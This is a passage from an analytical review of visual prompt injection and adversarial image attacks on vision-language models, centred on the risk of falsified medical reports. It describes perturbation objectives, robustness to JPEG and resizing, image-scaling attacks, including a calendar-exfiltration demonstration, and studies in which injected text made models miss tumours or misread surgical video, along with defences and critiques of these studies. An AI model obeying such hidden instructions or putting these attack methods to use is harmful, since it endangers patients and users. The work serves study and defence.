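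Another probable reason, at least for CoTTA, is that an attacker who hides an instruction in the pixels still has to get the model to obey it. A perturbation that imitates a picture of an instruction is unlikely to work much better than the instruction itself written in plain view. On the commercial models, plain written instructions produced the tool call in at most 18% of cases. The two tests may have used different wording, so the comparison is rough.

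### Making the model see something else

An attacker can get a false report without giving the model any instructions, by altering an image so that a diseased liver appears healthy to the model, which then describes it that way. Bailey and colleagues drew this distinction in 2023, noting that the attacks that transferred to other models changed what an image appeared to contain, while their own tried to hide instructions in it.

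Attacks of this kind have a different objective. The attacker picks a second image, x_t, showing what the model should see, and chooses δ to maximise

average over encoders E of sim(E(x + δ), E(x_t))

where E(x) is the list of numbers that an encoder produces for an image, and sim measures how similar two such lists are. The formula contains no output text. It asks only that several public encoders represent the altered image much as they represent x_t. If the target's own encoder does the same, the language model behind it will describe the wrong picture in its own words, and differences in tokens and formatting hardly matter.

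These attacks transfer to commercial models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, up from 40%, 40% and 85% with an earlier version of the method. The researchers found that shifting the crop of the image slightly gave an almost unrelated gradient, even when most of the pixels were the same, because the encoder's patches then fell in different places. Averaging the gradients from several crops keeps what they have in common, which transfers better.

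Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Beyond Random Starts*, with 1,000 pairs of images in each set. They asked each model for a short caption of the altered image and another of x_t. A language model then scored the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success.

| Target model | Photographs from ImageNet | Photographs from ObjectNet |
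|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.8% | 17.3% |

Their best result on GPT-6.1 Sol is well below the 61% that Zhao and colleagues report for the same model. The attacks were different, so the exact percentages matter little. But both groups found substantial transfer to models newer than the ones on which Chen and colleagues measured almost none, so better defences in commercial models can't explain the difference in transfer. The attacker's goal is the more likely cause, though nobody has run both kinds of attack on the same models and images.

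An attack's success depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. On six open models, one established method averaged 61.6% at a limit of 16/255 and 22.5% at 8/255. Shahgir and colleagues raised the 8/255 figure only to 25.4%. An attacker may therefore need a pattern that someone could notice to fool a commercial model, especially in the even black margin of a scan. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found direct transfer to commercial models harder and attributed this to the larger gap between them and the public models. It combined several public models to improve the results.

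Computing power is less of a barrier. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network that produces a perturbation directly from the two images, without calculating gradients for each new pair. On ImageNet photographs it averaged 53.4% on the open models, using about 1/150 of the computation of a standard attack that scored 48.5%. It did worse on unfamiliar kinds of image, scoring 19.9% on ObjectNet, so an attacker targeting CT scans would probably have to train it on CT scans.

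### From everyday photographs to a changed finding

The experiments on commercial models did not test whether a perturbation could make a model leave out a tumour, which is the case that matters most for a hospital. Chen and colleagues tested only tool calls and private details, so their zeros are little evidence on that question. Shahgir and colleagues did test changed descriptions, but with everyday photographs in which the attacker swapped one category of object for another.

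An attack that changes only one finding could be easier to transfer. The report can keep the right organ, the right view and most of its sentences, and only has to omit the lesion. A scan with a small tumour already looks much like a scan without one, so the attacker has less to change.

The similarity could also make the attack harder. General-purpose encoders learn mostly from everyday pictures and may represent the two scans almost identically. If their similarity is already 0.98 out of a possible 1, the attacker could raise it to 0.99 without removing whatever small signal the target model uses to detect the tumour. Public encoders trained on medical images might separate the scans better, which would help the attacker. Finding out which effect is stronger requires a test that counts missed lesions, because a caption could easily miss one and still score 0.5.

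Hospitals that run a model with published weights face a more immediate risk. An attacker who knows which model it is can download it and compute the perturbation on an exact copy, so the attack doesn't have to transfer from a different model. The 99% results from Bailey and colleagues and Yang and colleagues are the relevant ones here, although neither team worked with medical images. Many specialised report generators are exposed in this way, because their developers publish the weights or because the hospital wants to run an open model on its own computers and keep patient images in-house. Bailey and colleagues made the same point about open models in general, noting that many applications already relied on them.

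Training a public model further on private scans offers some protection, but it's hard to say how much. If the developer leaves the public encoder unchanged, the attacker still has an exact copy of the part that *Breaking the weakest link* attacks. If the developer retrains the encoder too, the attack has to transfer from the public model to a closely related one. Attacks didn't transfer at all between two sizes of Qwen3-VL when the goal was an exact tool call, but they transferred very well among most of the models related to BLIP-2 when the goal was a short wrong answer, which is more like a wrong finding.

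An attacker with an exact copy of the model still has to anticipate the hospital's preprocessing, since resizing or JPEG compression can weaken a pattern that depends on small differences between pixels. The weights of a public report generator usually come with the standard preprocessing code, but not with the code for any conversion the hospital's own systems apply beforehand.

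## What do compression and resizing do to an injected instruction?

Before the liver scan reaches the model, the hospital's systems may convert it to JPEG to save space, and the model's software may then resize it. Neither step was added for security, but both discard part of the image, including some of the attacker's signal. In theory a perturbation should lose more than readable words do, though the measurements are mixed. Resizing can also help the attacker, because some images show an instruction only after software has shrunk them.

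### What JPEG throws away

JPEG software separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at half the resolution. It then divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, which range from an even tone through broad stripes to something like a fine checkerboard. The strength of each pattern in a block is a number called a coefficient, F. The software stores

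round(F / q)

where q is a step size, and multiplies by q again when someone opens the file. Any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero, and its pattern disappears from the block. Fine patterns mostly get larger steps than broad ones, because people hardly notice when they are missing. A lower quality setting makes all the steps larger.

Suppose an attacker adds a signal to the even black margin of the scan, where every coefficient except the even tone starts at zero. With the step sizes that most JPEG software uses, the results are:

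| Added signal | Coefficient | Quality 90 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest pattern, up to 8 levels lighter or darker | 32 | 32 ÷ 20 rounds to 2, so it survives | 32 ÷ 99 rounds to 0, so it disappears |
| Finest pattern, up to 127 levels lighter or darker | 508 | 508 ÷ 20 rounds to 25, so it survives | 508 ÷ 99 rounds to 5, so it survives |
| Broadest stripe, up to 2 levels lighter or darker | 11 | 11 ÷ 2 rounds to 6, so it survives | 11 ÷ 11 rounds to 1, so it survives |

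The first row resembles the fine detail in a perturbation with a limit of 8/255. The second has the contrast of black letters on white paper. The third resembles the broad strokes of writing only 4 levels lighter than its surroundings, which a radiologist would probably not see. At quality 50, the faint writing survives better than a computed pattern four times as strong, because letter strokes are broad and JPEG preserves broad patterns better than fine detail. This does not show that a model can read writing that faint.

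JPEG compression blurs letters a little because they have sharp edges as well as broad strokes. It should weaken most perturbations without removing them entirely, because they contain some broad patterns as well as fine ones.

### How much of a perturbation survives

In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on a perturbation with a benign purpose. People could add the PrivMark pattern to their own photographs to stop VLMs from revealing their age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. The researchers computed it using the weights of LLaVA-1.5 and allowed changes of up to 26/255. One version makes the model omit these attributes from its description, and another makes it refuse direct questions about them. The first version is close to what the attacker in the liver case wants, because the model describes the picture but leaves out something plainly there.

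| Treatment of the photograph | Reduction in mentions of the attributes | Direct questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 72.7% |
| Resized to 0.9 of its width and height | 57.1% | 71.2% |
| JPEG at quality 90 | 50.5% | 44.8% |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 29.4% | 23.7% |

Without any perturbation, the model refused 2.8% of the direct questions. JPEG compression at quality 90 kept 84% of the perturbation's effect on descriptions but only 62% of its effect on refusals. At quality 50, it kept 49% and 33%. Even on one model, how well a perturbation survives compression depends on the JPEG quality and on which effect is measured.

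The slight resize, to 0.9 of the original size, kept 96% of one effect and 98% of the other. This makes sense because an image that size can still hold nearly every pattern, down to those that repeat every 2.2 original pixels. Halving the image would remove patterns that repeat more often than every 4 pixels and would presumably weaken the effects more, but Xing and colleagues didn't test it.

An attacker limited to smaller changes would probably lose more than these figures suggest. In the black margin, the finest pattern at 26 levels has a coefficient of 104, which just survives quality 50, while the same pattern at 8 levels disappears. However, the PrivMark pattern still reduced mentions of the attributes considerably at quality 50. Random noise of the same strength, without compression, reduced them by only 1.5% on this model.

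Xing and colleagues regard compression at quality 50 as a deliberate attempt to remove the pattern, since it visibly damages the photograph. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on images compressed more lightly, at quality 70, 80 and 90, where people can barely see a difference. When the models had to say which of two marked points was closer to the camera, their ranking changed considerably with the quality setting. On a general benchmark, the order changed only once. The first test has only about 100 questions, so a few different answers are enough to reorder the models, and some of the changes may be due to chance. Still, compression that removes the pattern could also remove other fine detail, such as small lesions, so a hospital that wanted to use it as a defence should first check that the model still finds lesions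 in the compressed scans.

### Preparing for compression in advance

The PrivMark figures describe a pattern whose makers did not prepare it for compression. An attacker who expects compression can include it in the search. The basic objective from the previous section looks for the δ that makes the attacker's text y* most probable on the altered image. The prepared version is

choose δ to maximise the average over t of P(y* | t(x + δ), p), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

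where t is one of the things that might happen to the image, such as JPEG at a certain quality or a resize to certain dimensions. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

Suppose the attacker has two candidate patterns. Pattern A produces the false report 99% of the time on the original file but only 5% of the time after JPEG compression. Pattern B produces it 90% of the time on the original and 80% of the time after compression. If the attacker tests only the original file, A looks better. If they average the two rates, A scores 52% and B scores 85%, so the search selects B.

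The method works because compression destroys some patterns more than others. Averaging favours the part of the signal that survives in every version of the image, which tends to be the broader part. This leaves the attacker with fewer patterns to choose from, so they may have to accept a lower success rate on the original file, as with pattern B, or make larger changes that a person is more likely to notice.

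Xing and colleagues list this method and restricting the perturbation to broad patterns as standard ways to make the perturbation more robust, but they tried neither, so it is unknown how much of the lost effect an attacker could recover for their pattern. That also depends on what the attacker knows. If a hospital always converts scans at the same quality and size, an attacker who finds this out needs to prepare for only one transformation.

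### Readable words after compression

For instructions written as words, the best figures come from the document test in which the model had to make an exact tool call. Chen and colleagues processed the images from their adaptive attack in two ways before giving them to the models. One was JPEG compression at a much lower quality. The other halved the resolution and then enlarged the image to its original size, which blurs the letters.

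| Treatment of the document image | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| JPEG at much lower quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halved and enlarged again | 4% | 25% | 57% |

These drops are surprisingly large if letters survive JPEG as well as the arithmetic suggests. Compression roughly halved the attack's successes on two of the models, and the PrivMark pattern lost a similar share at quality 50. The two experiments used different models, different goals and probably different compression, so they don't show that words and perturbations are equally fragile.

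One likely reason for the large falls is that the attack had to produce an exact result. If blurring makes the model misread one digit of an account number, the attempt fails. But a false finding in a report would survive a misread letter or two, so compression may protect reports less than the table suggests.

The other likely reason is that these models respond to how prominent the text is, as well as to whether they can read it. Very small letters had cut GPT-5.5's rate about as much as halving did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was less sensitive to both. Chen and colleagues didn't ask the models to read out the processed text, so their results don't show whether the models read the instruction poorly or were reluctant to obey it.

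They also optimised each line against the unprocessed image, without adapting the attack to the processing. An attacker who expected the halving could make the letters twice as large, so that they ended up at their original size. The line in these tests already filled the width of the page, so larger letters would spread it over two lines and make it easier to see. This matters only if a person looks at the document.

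### How resizing can make an instruction appear

Preprocessing can help the attacker as well as hinder them. Different resizing software can turn the same image into quite different pictures. Suppose a resizer has to reduce four pixels, with brightness values of 200, 200, 200 and 0, to a single pixel. If it keeps only the last pixel, the result is 0, which is black. If it averages all four, the result is 150, a mid-grey.

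An attacker could use such blocks to draw letters. In each block that forms part of a stroke, the pixel that the resizer keeps is black, and all other pixels in the image are 200. The model receives black letters on light grey. Someone looking at the full-size image sees roughly the average of each block, so the letters appear as 150 on a background of 200, which is still easy to notice.

An instruction that appears only after resizing is easier to hide when the image shrinks more. If software reduces an image from 4,368 pixels wide to 336, each new pixel replaces a 13-by-13 square of 169 pixels. If one of those pixels is black and the other 168 have a brightness of 200, the average brightness is still 198.8, so a person would see almost nothing. But a resizer that kept only the black pixel would produce solid black. Signal engineers call this effect aliasing, which occurs when samples are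 too far apart to capture the detail between them.

Most resizers compute each new pixel from more than one original pixel. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, takes a weighted average of 16 neighbouring pixels. Unless the software smooths the image first, it ignores the other 153 pixels in each square of 169. A resizer that averages the whole square leaves no ignored pixels for an attacker to exploit.

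*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) gives the general form of the attack. The attacker starts with an innocent image S and a target image T, and adds changes Δ to make A = S + Δ. The attack succeeds if

scale(A) ≈ T and A ≈ S

so the altered image looks like S at full size and like T after shrinking. The paper credits Xiao and colleagues with finding the weakness, which they published in 2019. Quiring and colleagues followed in 2020 with an analysis of the cause and two ways to prevent it, one of which changed the resizing while the other reconstructed the image.

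Later papers disagree about those defences. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) calls them provably effective. *Decamouflage* (2020) objects that they don't fit existing scaling algorithms and that reconstruction lowers image quality. Both can be right, since a defence can block an attack but be so inconvenient that developers don't install it.

Unlike a perturbation, an image-scaling attack doesn't require the model's weights or answers. The attacker only needs to know the dimensions and method the resizer uses. But the attack only hides the text until the image is resized, and the model may still ignore the words once they appear.

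A scaling attack on a report wouldn't need words, though. The target T could be the same liver scan with the tumour painted out. The radiologist would see the tumour, but the model would receive an image of a healthy liver and describe that image correctly in its report. Early work on classifiers also aimed to change what a picture seemed to contain, but the VLM studies below all concentrate on text.

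### The production systems

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, brought the method to VLMs. The researchers made large images with big dark areas that showed an instruction only after the service shrank the images. The attack worked on five Google products or interfaces (Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, and Google Assistant on an Android phone) and on Genspark, another company's AI agent.

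In the main demonstration, a user gave an ordinary-looking image to the command-line tool. The hidden instruction made the model send the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The user saw no preview of the shrunken image. Besides the resizing, the attack relied on an unsafe default setting in the Zapier connection, which approved every action without asking the user to confirm.

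Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image rather than the resized one the model received. This is worse than no preview for anyone checking a report against the image, because they can compare the text carefully with the preview and never learn that the model was given a different version.

An image made for one resizer may not work on another, and software libraries implement even the same resizing method differently. Trail of Bits therefore had to identify each system's resizer by sending it test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and looking at the distortions. This makes the attack harder for an outsider who can't test the target. Trail of Bits says the problem extends far beyond the systems it names, but its article shows only that the attack is possible and gives no success rates.

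Trail of Bits first recommends that systems stop shrinking images and limit the size of uploads instead. That would suit CT slices, which are often only 512 pixels wide, better than chest X-rays, which can be several times that. If a system must transform images, Trail of Bits advises showing the user exactly what the model receives. It considers the strongest defence to be a design that requires the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. That would have stopped the calendar theft, but it does little for a report, where the text itself is harmful without any further action. For a hospital, the preview is the most useful part of the advice, and storing the image the model received next to each report would let someone compare it with the original later.

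Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a conference talk on the same work, adds that attackers can also use other preprocessing steps, such as dithering, which imitates shades by mixing dots of a few colours. Fixing one resizer would not prevent those attacks.

### The 84.5% claimed for Chameleon

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, report a much higher success rate than the document tests suggest. Their program adds noise to a large image, sends the result to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and adjusts the noise based on the model's answers. The abstract claims 84.5% success, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt. Neither figure appears in the paper's results, which give 87 successes in 100 trials for one search method and 91 in 100 for another.

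The bigger problem is that the reported successes seem to include every attempt in which the noise changed the model's answer. The paper defines success as achieving the injected instruction or the attacker's goal, but its success rates are identical to the rates it reports for any unintended classification or response. If so, the experiment measured how often noise changed the answer, which is much easier to achieve than making the model follow an injected instruction.

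Zeeshan and Satti don't report two useful controls: how often random noise of the same strength changed the answers, and whether their images worked without any shrinking. Success barely varied between three resizing methods, from 86% to 92%, and they conclude that the attack generalises. But the success of an attack that relied on resizing should depend on which pixels the resizer uses, as Trail of Bits found. The even results suggest that the noise was disturbing the model in some other way.

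The noise wasn't especially subtle either, although the paper calls it imperceptible. By the paper's own measure of visual distance, the noise typically changed each value by about 18 to 22 brightness levels, more than the strictest limits in the perturbation experiments allowed at any pixel. The reported numbers of queries and rounds are also inconsistent. Each round of the search queries the model at least once, yet the simpler method reportedly used about 12 queries per trial and took an average of 23 rounds to succeed.

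These results all come from one model and 20 images, and 84.5% is not a usable estimate of how often a model would follow an instruction hidden this way. Using feedback from the target to improve a scaling attack is still reasonable, and an adaptive search did help Chen and colleagues.

### Letters hidden in texture

The most careful study so far, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), hides text by a different method. It uses an image generator to make busy scenes, such as coffee beans in a basket or a snowy forest, in which broad areas of light and dark form letters. At 512 by 512 pixels, the texture distracts from the letters. Shrinking the image smooths the texture away and leaves the letters visible. The two-phrase images of İncidelen and colleagues, in which models could read the soft phrase only in small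 versions, rely on much the same effect.

With this method, the letters would appear even if the resizing software averaged every pixel perfectly, because they are already in the image at a coarse scale.

The researchers generated images in batches of 5,000 and kept those in which an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, missed the text at full size but read it at 64 by 64 pixels. They trained the generator further on these images and repeated the process. Then they made 300 test images from 30 short commands and 10 scenes, and fixed the set before showing it to any of the four commercial models. An attempt counted as a success only if the model did not report the text at 512 pixels but did report it in the smaller version.

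| Target model | Shrunk to 64 × 64 | Shrunk to 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.33% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.67% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.67% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.33% | 7.0% |
| Average | 58.75% | 17.68% |

The average was 6.85% at 224 by 224 pixels and 5.60% at 336 by 336. An existing generator that blends shapes into pictures reached 41.08% at the smallest size without the repeated training. The new method improved on that, but anyone with existing tools could have achieved a good part of the result.

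These percentages measure whether the models read the hidden command, not whether they followed it. The prompt asked each model to describe the image and say what text, words or messages it could see. The attack counted as a success even if the model only reported the hidden command.

The size of the shrunken image limits the threat even more. LLaVA took images of 336 by 336 pixels in 2023, and a document or scan shrunk to 64 by 64 would be useless for most work. The researchers call this setting a stress test. It might matter for software that looks at thumbnails, for example to sort pictures before a second model examines them. If each letter takes 6 pixels, a line holds only about ten characters, which is enough for a short command but not for a false finding that includes an organ and a measurement.

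Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested whether reading an injected instruction led to acting on it. They placed the images on a web page with both ordinary and attacker-controlled buttons, and compared the results with those for baseline images.

| | Gemini 3 Flash, baseline | Gemini 3 Flash, attack | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the hidden text | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
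| Did something the attacker wanted | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

Across 300 images for each agent, harmful actions rose from 7 to 12 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The agents were also instructed to identify any hidden text and to use the controls on the page, which should have made the attack easier.

Those instructions also affect the reading figures. The page displayed the images at their full 512 by 512 pixels, where the text was supposed to go unnoticed, and Gemini 3 Flash still reported it two-thirds of the time. A model's failure to mention text in a general description is therefore weak evidence that it can't see the text. A reviewer who wants to know what is in an image should ask the model specifically about hidden writing.

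### Filters and the check across sizes

The same paper tested whether preprocessing would remove the hidden letters. This experiment used a different set of 100 images, a small open model and a looser rule for what counted as reading the text, so its percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones. The attack succeeded in 68% of cases without a defence. The rate stayed between 67% and 69% with resizing by averaging, median filtering (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours), JPEG compression at quality 75, a slight blur or random masking.

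This isn't surprising, because all of these treatments remove or disturb the fine detail that was hiding the message. Two of them, averaging and median filtering, are standard defenses against the older scaling attack, which relies on carefully placed dots. They do nothing against letters that are many pixels wide.

A detector called ScaleGuard has a model read an image at 512 pixels and again in nine smaller versions, made by using three methods to shrink it to each of three sizes. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text missing from the large version appears consistently in the small ones.

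The ScaleGuard detector cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 new attack images and rejected none of 70 matching clean images. Zhao, Ji and colleagues then gave the attacker access to ScaleGuard and one round of retraining on images that had got past it. On 40 further images, the adapted attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. The attacker got better at evading ScaleGuard, which rejected 27.5% of the images instead of 40.0%, but the images also became less effective.

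One round of adaptation is a mild test, since a determined attacker would continue. The figures also depend heavily on how success is scored. Requiring an exact match lowered the success rate on the 70 images from 61.4% to 15.7% without the detector, and adding the detector lowered it further to 5.7%. In the adaptive test, only seven attacks succeeded under the exact-match rule without the detector, which stopped four of them.

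Zero false alarms out of 70 is encouraging, but the true rate could still be about 4%, which would mean 40 wrongly rejected scans in every thousand. Each check also requires reading the image ten times, and the paper doesn't report how long that takes.

### Which steps remove which signals

The results so far fit together fairly well if one sorts the attacker's signals by how fine they are:

| Step | Fine perturbation | Readable words | Dots placed for a resizer | Broad letters in texture |
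|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild JPEG | Weakens it | Probably little effect | Probably weakens them | Little effect |
| Heavy JPEG | Removes half or more of the effect | Halves success on some models | Probably removes many | Untested |
| Slight resize | Little effect | Probably little effect | Depends on the method | Probably little effect |
| Strong shrinking | Probably removes much of it | Makes small letters illegible | Can reveal the message | Reveals the message |
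| Averaging while shrinking | Probably removes much of it | Same as strong shrinking | Removes them | Little effect |
| Check across sizes | Not designed for it | Misses words legible at full size | Should detect hidden text | Cuts success by more than half |

The cells marked "probably" and "should" are inferences from how the methods work, because no study has run all these signals through all these steps. A perturbation computed over many transformations would survive these steps better than the first column suggests.

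A hospital could combine several steps, such as averaging while it shrinks an image, compressing it and then comparing sizes. This would make an attack harder for someone who doesn't know the sequence. But every step has to leave the scan good enough to diagnose, which limits how much it can remove. If a tumour differs from the surrounding liver by a few levels of grey, processing harsh enough to erase every signal of that strength will also erase the tumour.

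Compression and resizing can remove an injected instruction, such as the faint line in the liver case, if it is small or faint enough. But resizing treats the line's letters the same way as those of the patient label, which the hospital needs the model to read. If an attacker writes the line at the label's size and contrast, any setting that destroys it will also destroy the patient's name.

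## What happened when researchers put text into medical images?

If an attacker's text survives preprocessing, the report depends on how the model responds to it. Since 2024, several groups have added text to medical images and counted how often models gave a wrong diagnosis. Some added instructions for the model, while others added only false evidence and asked for a diagnosis.

### An order to overlook the tumour

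Clusmann and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the liver case. They collected 18 images of highly suspicious-looking tumours that tissue tests had confirmed as cancer. The set included three liver CT scans, three liver MRI scans, three liver ultrasound scans, three endoscopy images of the gut, three skin photographs and three microscope slides. The user's request was to describe the image and fill in a template, while the injected instruction was to name the organ but call it healthy. A physician then checked whether each answer reported the tumour.

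| Model | Tumours missed without the instruction | Tumours missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The researchers left out a fifth model, Gemini 1.5, because its safeguards blocked radiology images. The attack worked on all six kinds of image. On average it raised the share of missed tumours by 32 percentage points for ultrasound and endoscopy, 49 for MRI, 58 for CT and 61 for microscope slides. With three cases of each kind, only the gap between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant.

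These rates combine tests in which the researchers put the instruction in the typed request, in the image itself, or in another image sent just before it in the same conversation. The instruction did less harm in the earlier image, but that placement matters because a CT examination can have hundreds of slices. If a hospital sends them in one conversation, text on one slice could affect what the model writes about the others.

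The number of attacks is also unclear. The abstract gives 594, but the counts for the four models add up to 509, and the count for Claude 3 Opus is only half that for GPT-4o.

Hiding the text barely weakened the attack on GPT-4o and Reka Core, which missed about as many tumours when the letters were tiny, or dark grey on near-black, as when they were large and clear. Low contrast did weaken the attack on the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% of tumours instead of 58%, and Claude 3 Opus missed 14% instead of 69%. Claude 3 Opus missed 35% with no attack at all, so the faint instruction probably had no effect on it, and the gap between 14% and 35% shows how much results from so few cases can vary.

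### A false finding in place of an order

Pathologists often write diagnoses on glass slides in pen, so a note stating a diagnosis is less out of place in a medical image than an instruction to call an organ healthy. *A pen mark is all you need*, a December 2024 preprint by Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, reports a survey of five German pathology departments. On average, 18% of slides had pen marks, and two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text. A wrong note could therefore mislead a model even without an attacker.

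The researchers added digitally handwritten labels to 42 slides, giving the tumour stage, the number of affected lymph nodes or the type of mutation. Without a label, the average accuracy of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ranged from 31% to 64%, depending on the task. They got every answer wrong when the label was false, and got 100%, 100% and 84% right when it was correct. The researchers had also told the models to flag anything suspicious or conflicting, but the models flagged slides with false labels more often than unlabelled slides in only one of the three tasks.

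In a second test, a logo was enough to change the models' answers. The models had to identify the organ in 30 slides of prostate or ovarian cancer, shown with and without the watermark of an invented cancer centre. The watermark named an organ but gave no information about the patient. The models were right 18% to 43% of the time without a watermark, 0% to 9% when it named the wrong organ, and 90% to 100% when it named the right one.

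The models may have relied almost entirely on the label partly because these tasks were hard. They read tissue poorly, so the label was the better clue whenever it was correct. The results with correct labels also suggest that if a hospital tests a model before buying it and leaves the pathologist's notes on the slides, it may be measuring how well the model reads handwriting rather than tissue.

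Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, used far more cases. They gave ten models 600 brain MRI studies and asked only whether a tumour was present. Some images had a visible radiology report written on them, and others had text that, according to the paper, human reviewers couldn't see. These are the median results across the ten models:

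| Condition | Accuracy | Tumour-free scans called tumours | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 69% | 41% | – |
| Visible report | – | 100% | 97% |
| Invisible text | 43% | 84% | 57% |
| Invisible text, with a defensive prompt | 56% | 67% | 44% |

With the visible report, specificity (the share of tumour-free scans a model correctly calls tumour-free) fell to zero in all ten models. These false alarms are the opposite of the error in the liver case. They can lead to needless tests or treatment, but they at least give a doctor a reason to look at the scan again.

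The success rates of 57% and 44% may overstate the attack's effect. In both rows, accuracy and success add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted every wrong answer as a successful attack. But the models gave wrong answers 31% of the time without any added text. On that reading, the invisible text raised the error rate by 26 percentage points, from 31% to 57%, and the defensive prompt removed about half of the increase.

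The visible report was false evidence. It is unclear from the abstract whether the invisible text was also a report or was an instruction, so the 57% can't be assigned to either kind. Ten models, 600 studies and five conditions would give 30,000 answers, but the abstract gives 27,000 without explaining the difference. Nine models would produce 27,000, as would ten models with half the studies left out of one condition.

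Models can also favour text over images when the text is separate from the image. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) studied models that interpret medical images together with the accompanying clinical reports, and they note that these models frequently overlook critical visual cues in favour of the text.

### False readouts in surgical video

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 short video clips of keyhole surgery and colonoscopy, with questions such as whether a needle was still inside the patient or whether a polyp was visible. In the top right corner of the video, they added a line of text that gave a wrong result and looked like the status display of another detection system. They varied how long the line stayed on screen and, for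 comparison, also typed a false statement into the request.

| Model | Accuracy with no attack | False statement typed | Overlay in first frame | Overlay in last frame | Overlay in first half | Overlay throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |
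| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |

The overlay lowered accuracy most when it stayed on screen, but putting it in a single frame still lowered the accuracy of o4-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI, by about a third. A 30-second clip has about 750 frames, but models usually receive only a sample of them, so the altered frame was probably more than one in 750 of those the model received.

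When the overlay stayed on throughout, it did about as much damage as the typed statement. Plain instructions in images did far less damage in the document tests by Chen and colleagues. Those tests used different models and tasks, but the wording may also matter, because a status line contains no instruction for a model to reject.

One weakness of the baseline figures is that every clip in the tests for needles, sponges, specimen bags, bleeding and polyps contained what the model was asked to find, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% without an attack. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this in a second experiment on bleeding, using ten clips that showed it and ten that didn't. The overlay always gave the wrong answer.

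| Model | Bleeding clips, no overlay | Bleeding clips, "no bleeding" overlay | Bleeding-free clips, no overlay | Bleeding-free clips, "bleeding" overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 90% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 73% | 20% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 70% | 3% |

The overlay pushed the models' answers towards "no" on one set of clips and towards "yes" on the other, so the content of the text must have mattered. If the text had only distracted the models or covered something important, it would probably not have shifted answers in both directions. The models lost less accuracy than in the pen-mark experiment, perhaps because bleeding is easier to recognise than a mutation.

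Less conspicuous text had mixed effects. When the researchers placed the false result among ordinary equipment readings, o4-mini-high scored 50% on the bleeding clips, the same as with the standard overlay, and Qwen 2.5-VL scored 58%. Both Gemini models stayed at 90% or above. With red letters a fifth of the standard size, the four models scored between 73% and 88%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a surgical team watching the screen isn't a sufficient safeguard. That is plausible for text that blends in with equipment readings, but they report no test in which surgeons looked for it.

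The researchers also asked the models to judge the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before giving a verdict. With the overlay, o4-mini-high's accuracy fell from 73% to 37% on flow and from 73% to 33% on quantity, and its verdict was right 37% of the time. In all four models, accuracy fell most on flow and quantity, and less on colour. The researchers conclude that the overlay disrupts perception at an early stage rather than overriding the final decision.

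This claim goes further than the evidence, because the models wrote these judgements with the overlay already in their input. The overlay's statement that there is no bleeding could therefore lead a model to write that there is no active flow, even if its vision encoder registered the flow. The experiment does show that an injected falsehood can change the supporting details as well as the verdict, so a false radiology report could include a description that appears to support its conclusion.

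### Does medical training help?

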